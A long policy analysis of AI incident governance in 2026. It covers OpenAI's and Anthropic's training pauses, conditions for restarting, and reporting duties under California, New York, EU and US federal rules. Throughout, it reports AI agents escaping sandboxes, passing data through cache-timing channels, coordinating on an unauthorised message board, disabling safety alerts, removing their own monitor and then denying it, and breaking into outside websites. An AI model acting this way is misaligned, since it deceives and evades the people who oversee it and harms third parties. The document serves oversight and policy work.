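*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's summer measures. OpenAI halted a wide range of work at first, then quickly restored a limited way to run code and assessed the remaining jobs one by one. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first, which was sensible because a pause will last longer if it also stops the people working on the problem. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The only figure it published was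 for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the hold on the largest run ended on August 28.

OpenAI also paused a model designed to work on one objective for a long time. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. The same persistence made the model useful, and it found a significantly better method in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. A developer that wants to keep the useful persistence can't just train the model to give up sooner, so it is hard to end such a pause with a simple fix.

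News reports gave different reasons for the September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked it to agents' activity on government websites. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, linked it to the escape on September 20, when a model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The escape is the more likely trigger, because OpenAI counted 11 days from September 20 to the restart on October 1.

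Anthropic's pauses that summer were narrower. It halted its cyber evaluations on the day it began looking for break-ins and, according to its August post on alignment and security, also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) mentions a temporary halt to some tests that gave models internet access.

By contrast, no incident forced Anthropic to delay its next flagship model. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they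 will make up for part of the lost time. He warned that he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to do something similar, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors.

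A promise to pause is most useful when a pause would be costly and managers would prefer to avoid it, so the fact that Anthropic delayed a major training run without the pledge doesn't show that the pledge made little difference. In the stopping rule, the pledge kept *C* out of the decision, and the new policy lets competition back in. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough and wants the rules written into US law.

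Postponing a release is a much weaker measure than stopping training or internal use, because it protects customers but doesn't contain a model that is misbehaving inside the company. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

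### What has to be true before a restart

OpenAI ended its September pause on October 1, when it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models. It didn't disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so nobody outside the company could question the conditions for restarting before they took effect.

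The main condition was a test of the company's defences, in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache, without any network connection or shared file, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

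The company then concluded, in a statement The Tribune quotes, that it had not found an easy way onto the internet that agents could also hide from its monitors. This is a fairly low standard, because it allows routes that take effort to exploit and easy routes that set off an alarm. The easy routes are acceptable only if someone can stop the agents before they do damage, so the restart depended heavily on the monitors and the shutdown system working.

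A developer that has found and fixed many flaws still doesn't know how many are left. It could estimate this by having two teams search independently and comparing their results. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with five on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws, which suggests that it found about a third of all the flaws, so the total would be around 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. If nearly all the flaws were on both lists, the developer would have a much better reason to restart.

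OpenAI already has some of the material for such a comparison. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

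The most convincing part of the restart is that OpenAI removed the live internet access the model had misused. Its frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages instead. This resembles Gruetzemacher's proposal to restart systems in a "safe mode" after an incident, but he intended that mode as a temporary stage for diagnosis. OpenAI presents offline training as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it may last much longer.

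These conditions mostly concerned the environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, which is a good reason not to rely on their behaviour. But better containment doesn't fix whatever led the model to look for a way out. In the first week after the restart, one OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts and another removed its own monitor. Neither case shows that the new isolation failed, but they illustrate why a secure sandbox is not enough for agents that also do ordinary work inside the company.

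When a training run restarts, the model keeps what it learned before the stop. If it earned rewards for misbehaving, resuming from the latest saved version preserves the habit. The developer therefore has to check when the behaviour began and may have to go back to an earlier version. August's condition for the largest run, which required more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, came closer to addressing this problem than September's repairs did.

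In September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. By November, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is better than a manager's judgement that enough has changed, because the developer has to write down its reasons and others can find the weak points.

Whoever approves the safety case should have no stake in the schedule and should be able to refuse. A team that approves its own safety case will probably convince itself that the case is sound, especially after two weeks without results. The safety case should also state which observations would prove it wrong. For example, if it assumes that agents can't communicate between runs, a single message from one run to another should stop the job automatically.

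## What the law requires developers to report

No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI notified the European authorities, though the EU's rules can be read as not requiring this. US and EU legislators have mostly made reporting depend on serious harm, and no one was known to have been hurt by the time the 2026 incidents ended.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

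The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face incident |
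|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale described below | Far too little damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Debatable |

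A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The property damage threshold is not far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start classifying an event as more serious than a Deviation.

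A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later, so it doesn't need to understand the cause before filing.

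Only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

### Why the Hugging Face incident did not count

California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. The first and third kinds of incident require an injury, so neither applies even if OpenAI did lose control. The second kind covers conduct like the agents' cyberattack, which they carried out without meaningful oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

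The officials' conclusion is more open to argument for the fourth kind, which requires no harm. The agents used an unauthorised message board, and some appeared to disguise the commands they ran. SB 53 exempts tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but that exemption probably doesn't apply because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking.

However, the known disguises targeted the benchmark's scorer, and agents wrote openly about exceeding their task. Breaking out of a sandbox is not deceptive in itself. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 doesn't define how large an increase is material.

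The fourth kind better fits a smaller case from October, in which an agent removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends almost entirely on whether one agent's tampering demonstrates a higher risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The developer makes that judgement first, in private, and has an interest in finding no higher risk.

A lower threshold would not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report what its responders found on June 27, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, a day after the first confirmed leak.

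### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta is also pursuing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on October 1 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

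These claims don't depend on SB 53's thresholds, and they could lead a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 punishes a missed report only with a fine. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts the lawsuit's fines at $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The total will depend on what the court counts as a single violation.

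Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's timeline partly supports this, because responders knew in June that agents were using the package server to move around the research network. It is less clear that they should have foreseen a break-in at another company. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

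Bonta also says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. If he wins on that point, companies will have a stronger reason to disclose what their models do. But the suit came four months after the attack, and litigation like this can't give officials a warning while an agent is still active.

### Protected employees and confidential risk reports

SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns. They may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

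Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The monthly updates provide the feedback that Carlucci and colleagues could not find in companies' public documents.

These protections would probably not have covered the team that saw the message board in May. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53. A good-faith belief is enough for the internal channel, but a few odd messages on a server would hardly support even a good-faith belief. California's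 general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of the law, but it isn't obvious that an agent leaving notes for other agents violates any law.

Officials might learn about such behaviour earlier from the periodic reports on internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

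The summaries could describe agents that are starting to get around oversight, long before anyone is hurt. But developers are only required to summarise assessments, so they can leave out an observation that nobody has assessed. The May sighting would have reached the state only if someone at OpenAI had already recognised that it mattered.

The public will see information from the incident reports in the emergency office's first annual report, which is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. If developers generally conclude that their incidents fall below the threshold, the report could include almost nothing about a year in which agents broke into several companies.

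### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it in December 2025, and an amendment the following spring brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act now identifies large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of computing power.

New York's final definition of a critical safety incident also closely follows California's, and a model's deception counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The biggest difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Both states shorten it to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may pass them on to the attorney general or other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's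 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department's own annual reports start in 2028.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists further differences. New York's law covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state. It requires developers to register, but has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

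The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition. The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident might well have met that test. Adopting California's definition spares companies from applying two definitions, but it excludes most precursor incidents.

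Members of the public can file reports in both states, so a company that catches an intruding AI agent could alert officials before the developer notices anything. In New York, the public's reports contain the same four items as a developer's, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. California's emergency office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

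### The European duties

The EU's AI Act places its duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

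- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define how long an undue delay is. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for a first report. The deadlines run from when a company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved.

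| Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights |
| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |

Companies have half as long to report a serious breach as to report a death, presumably because a breach can spread while officials wait for the report. Companies must provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

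The five-day category fits the Hugging Face incident far better than anything in SB 53. GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, so the deadline would have been July 25, and OpenAI had told the public by then.

OpenAI may not have been required to make the notification, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A lawyer could argue that the incident was exempt as research, or that the use of GPT-5.6 Sol brought it within the rules. The case for a duty to notify would be weaker for a break-in carried out entirely by an unreleased model.

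Fines can also be larger in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million there, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

The EU rules have two gaps that matter for early detection. First, the code treats near misses only as supporting information in a report on a serious incident. Second, companies must report a model's risks to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, so they may not have to report on a model they never release. California's confidential summaries cover internal use more directly.

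### Federal law and the White House's demand

Federal law imposes no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a September explainer on the news site CNA. Some general laws apply to parts of an incident. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule mainly protects investors in the breached company, so if a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim is more likely than the developer to have something to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private companies when the summer's incidents occurred, though Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October.

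All 50 states require companies to notify people about breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. Those laws could apply when an agent downloads user data in bulk, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, but not when an agent takes over a server with no personal data on it. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misrepresents how safe its systems are, but it first has to find out what the company didn't disclose.

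Two Senate proposals would go further. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The other would create a duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce ask companies for evidence of their precautions. The reporting bill is more relevant to loss of control because it would cover even failed attempts to evade oversight. Both were still proposals in mid-September.

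In October the White House acted without waiting for Congress. President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 ("super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI). After Anthropic revealed that Claude had filed visa applications on a live government website, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force considers this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The article mentions no sanctions and no way to check compliance.

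*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that within days, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. On October 17, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This implies that reporting was not already a legal duty. The task force's recommendations are due by February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation.

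A developer that wants government contracts, or fears what officials would do if they learned about an incident from someone else, may still find it unwise to ignore the White House. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. The task force may lead to more prosecutions, but it creates no duty to report.

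### The voluntary federal practices

A week after the White House called reporting a duty, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance that treats much of it as voluntary. The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies' definition of a control incident covers events whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies. The May message board at least looks like a near-miss, since it gave agents an unapproved way to coordinate.

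According to the National Law Review's summary of reporting practices, a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems it used only to reach the final target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. After meeting its legal obligations, the developer should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, explaining both which systems the agent entered and why it acted as it did. Such a report would have helped in the Medicare case, which OpenAI reported only as a security vulnerability.

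The agencies also want companies to preserve the evidence an investigator would need, such as model weights, intermediate model versions, tamper-resistant logs and records of actions that controls blocked. They recommend that people verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the one that misbehaved. This recommendation is useful given how heavily METR's review relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

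The document is not legal guidance, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. Plaintiffs and insurers could hold companies to that benchmark, which could matter more than any fine in SB 53. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so the practices don't yet specify which near-misses are serious enough to share.

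California could give federal reporting guidance legal force. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of SB 53's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. The October practices cover far more events than SB 53, but they probably don't qualify while reporting those events is voluntary.

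Since then, NIST has mostly announced plans. On November 2 it sent out *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without an attacker. NIST will also examine what AI incident reports should contain, but none of this requires developers to submit them.

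### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Harm required? | Near misses count? | Outside investigation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | For three of the four kinds | No, unless the deception category applies | No |
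| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Closely follows California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | As in California | As in California | No |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, though a serious cybersecurity breach is enough under the code | Only as supporting information | No |
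| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors and the public | A material impact, actual or likely | No | No |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, sometimes regulators | The exposure is enough | No | Not generally |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
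| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or near-miss | Voluntary beyond existing legal duties | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | No | Yes | No, but advisable |

Only the voluntary practices clearly cover near-misses. They are also the only ones that call for the kind of report that might have drawn outside attention to the message board before July.

Companies may hesitate to volunteer such reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the Attorney General, who enforces the law, can see them.

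The state and EU deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. If they had covered notice to the affected party, OpenAI would have missed all of them, because it didn't notify that party about the Medicare portal for at least 29 days. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false homicide tip nine days after finding it. It would have missed New York's deadline but met California's with six days to spare, even though the tip was 81 days old by then.

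## What regulators and outside investigators can add

A developer bears the whole cost of pausing a suspicious run but may bear only part of the harm that the pause prevents. In the earlier stopping example, the threshold for pausing was 6.25% instead of 0.625% for a developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss.

Competition widens this gap, while liability narrows it. The table uses invented costs and, as before, assumes that a stop has an 80% chance of preventing the harm.

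| The developer's situation | Cost of stopping | Its share of the loss | It stops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would pay the whole loss | $1 million | $200 million | 0.625% |
| It would pay a tenth | $1 million | $20 million | 6.25% |
| It would pay a tenth, and a pause also loses it $3 million of business to a competitor | $4 million | $20 million | 25% |
| The same competitor, but courts would make it pay half the loss | $4 million | $100 million | 5% |

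US law currently does little to raise the developer's share. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the federal computer-crime statute requires proof that an attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation. When an agent acts on its own, it is hard to name anyone who intended that. California is suing OpenAI on other grounds, but the fines it seeks are small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found both OpenAI entities named in the suit liable for 80 violations each, the fines would total $400,000. The state also claims profits from the disputed practices, which could cost OpenAI far more.

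### Why companies disclose incidents, and why they don't

The lawsuit also contains the first rough measure of how much a developer does not disclose. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most about a third. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports and not confirmed cyberattacks.

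Many of the undisclosed cases may be trivial, but outsiders can't check. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the three companies that Gemini had entered, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

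Yet companies sometimes publish embarrassing accounts that no law requires. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an example from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents went looking for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into a database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they noticed and twice found their way back to the real one. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November. Trajectory acknowledged in its report that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight.

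Neely thinks each organisation was open mainly because it knew the other would publish. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it keeps quiet and someone else reveals the incident, it pays the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. Disclosure is then the cheaper choice if

**chance of exposure × ($10 million + penalty) > $10 million**

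If the only penalty is California's maximum fine of $1 million, the company should disclose only if it thinks exposure is at least 91% likely. With a European fine of $600 million, a chance of 1.6% would be enough.

This is also why developers' concern for their reputation is a poor guarantee of early warning. If an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may find out and disclose it. But behaviour inside a developer's own systems, such as agents leaving notes for one another on an internal server, gives the earliest warning and is the easiest to keep quiet, because almost nobody outside could learn of it.

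### Self-policing under the White House accord

The White House prefers to leave the matter largely to the companies. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. News reports at the time said these included internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

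The best argument for the accord is that six competitors accepted it together. A company that tightens its controls alone risks falling behind the others, as in the third row of the table, and a shared commitment reduces that risk if everyone keeps it. Companies can also change an internal control in days, while a new law takes months or years.

But a company can abandon a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to an earlier federal plan on similar grounds, arguing that rules that depend on who runs the company aren't really a safety regime.

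Supporters could reply that public promises sometimes gain legal force. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a company that signed the accord and then ignored it would give prosecutors a similar argument. Even so, the accord barely weakens the case for relying on developers. An outside auditor would see some of the evidence, but the accord would give nobody new the power to stop a system, and the harm from an incident would fall on the same people as before.

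### Mandatory reports and independent investigations

GovAI starts from the fact that the public learned about the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its policy brief recommends seven reforms:

- make companies report near misses as well as incidents
- cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use
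- have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious cases, including near misses
- make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly
- require plans to fix each failure, check that companies carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry

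METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents, and the limits that OpenAI set on its review of the Hugging Face attack are a good argument for them. An investigator with legal powers could choose the dates, question the responders and order the company to keep its logs, so the developer would no longer be the only party with access to the evidence.

Outside investigators could also examine incidents that no single company can explain. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft European guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. In such a case, each company's logs might look normal, and only someone with all of them could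 see the problem.

Investigations are limited because they begin after the event, and they may take months, while the developer trains another model. Air crash investigations also begin too late to help the passengers on that flight, but their findings make later flights safer. GovAI's plan to follow up on repairs has the same purpose.

Near-miss reports could arrive early enough to help with the same incident. California's advisers now propose a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline for near misses, its report would have been due on June 29, two days after its responders identified the message board. That was eight days before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations and 12 days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. An official might at least have asked why the evaluation was still running. However, the requirement would have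 helped only if OpenAI had recognised a near miss, and its staff thought the run could continue.

### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators embedded in an AI company don't have to wait for it to report an incident. In September, Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement for AI companies and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that within a week, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked state agencies how the law could require external evaluators.

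On June 27, an embedded evaluator with no stake in the benchmark might have objected when on-call staff advised against stopping the run. But the evaluator would have needed to see the alert, understand it and know whom to call.

Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and describes a possible remedy. State officials would assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.

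Embedding evaluators in the company would help, but they also need the right to contact a regulator without the company's permission. Otherwise the company still decides who outside learns of a problem. With that right, embedding would do more than any other proposal here to change who sees the evidence, because evaluators could watch events as they happen. It would not change who can stop the system unless evaluators could also pause a run. Letting them order a short pause seems reasonable, since a mistaken one would usually do little harm.

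### Independent audits

An auditor checks a company against a standard, usually at fixed intervals. Illinois's law on frontier developers, SB 315, includes independent audits. Fischer and Presta report that it takes effect at the start of 2027, with the same 72-hour reporting window as New York's law and essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. An early draft of a federal bill would have required audits by licensed organisations every six months, according to the forum post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*.

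If audits are six months apart, a problem that starts at a random time will exist for about three months on average before an auditor could find it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that whole period could easily fall between two audits.

Auditors can test whether a developer would catch an incident, either by staging misbehaviour without telling the monitoring team or by checking that the developer can find every running copy of a model. Fixing flaws like those METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring makes the developer better at detecting incidents, which is probably more useful than trying to replace it as the first detector.

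California's advisers want continuous assessment during training, development and deployment, which would make auditors more like embedded evaluators. They also want auditors to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Both auditors and regulators would then see the evidence, but audits alone wouldn't let regulators stop anything.

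The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that, with only about five frontier developers, a government body could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. The government body would have to recruit the same scarce experts, but it wouldn't depend on the developers for business.

### The power to order a shutdown

Of these proposals, only state emergency powers would directly change who can stop a system. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that required a kill switch, but he now supports one. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants the legislature to pass his proposals before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to put a shutdown power into law.

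According to UA.News, the power would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

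Officials could make serious mistakes because they know much less about a model than its developer does, and a mistaken order could interrupt services that many people rely on. A governor might also be tempted to use the power against a company for political reasons. The court review and the requirement to use the least restrictive measures are sensible protections against both risks. A state could also limit the harm from a mistake by starting with a short freeze on one activity, as a careful developer would.

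Getting information is a harder problem. The developer holds the evidence that would justify an order, so a company that fears a shutdown has a new reason to play down what it sees. A state with the power to stop models but no right to the evidence could learn less than before. The proposal makes more sense alongside audits and incident reports, which is how California's advisers present it.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another forum post, describes a federal bill called FRONTIER that combines audits, incident reports and an emergency authority, but also overrides state law in three areas. If the bill passed and those areas included emergency orders, a federal official would hold the power to issue them instead of California.

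### Penalties, safe harbours and confidential reports

A fine for concealing an incident gives a company a reason to report it, but liability for the incident itself discourages reporting. In the lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the Associated Press notes that Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint cites the company's own October report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Company lawyers who read the complaint will presumably scrutinize the next candid report much more closely.

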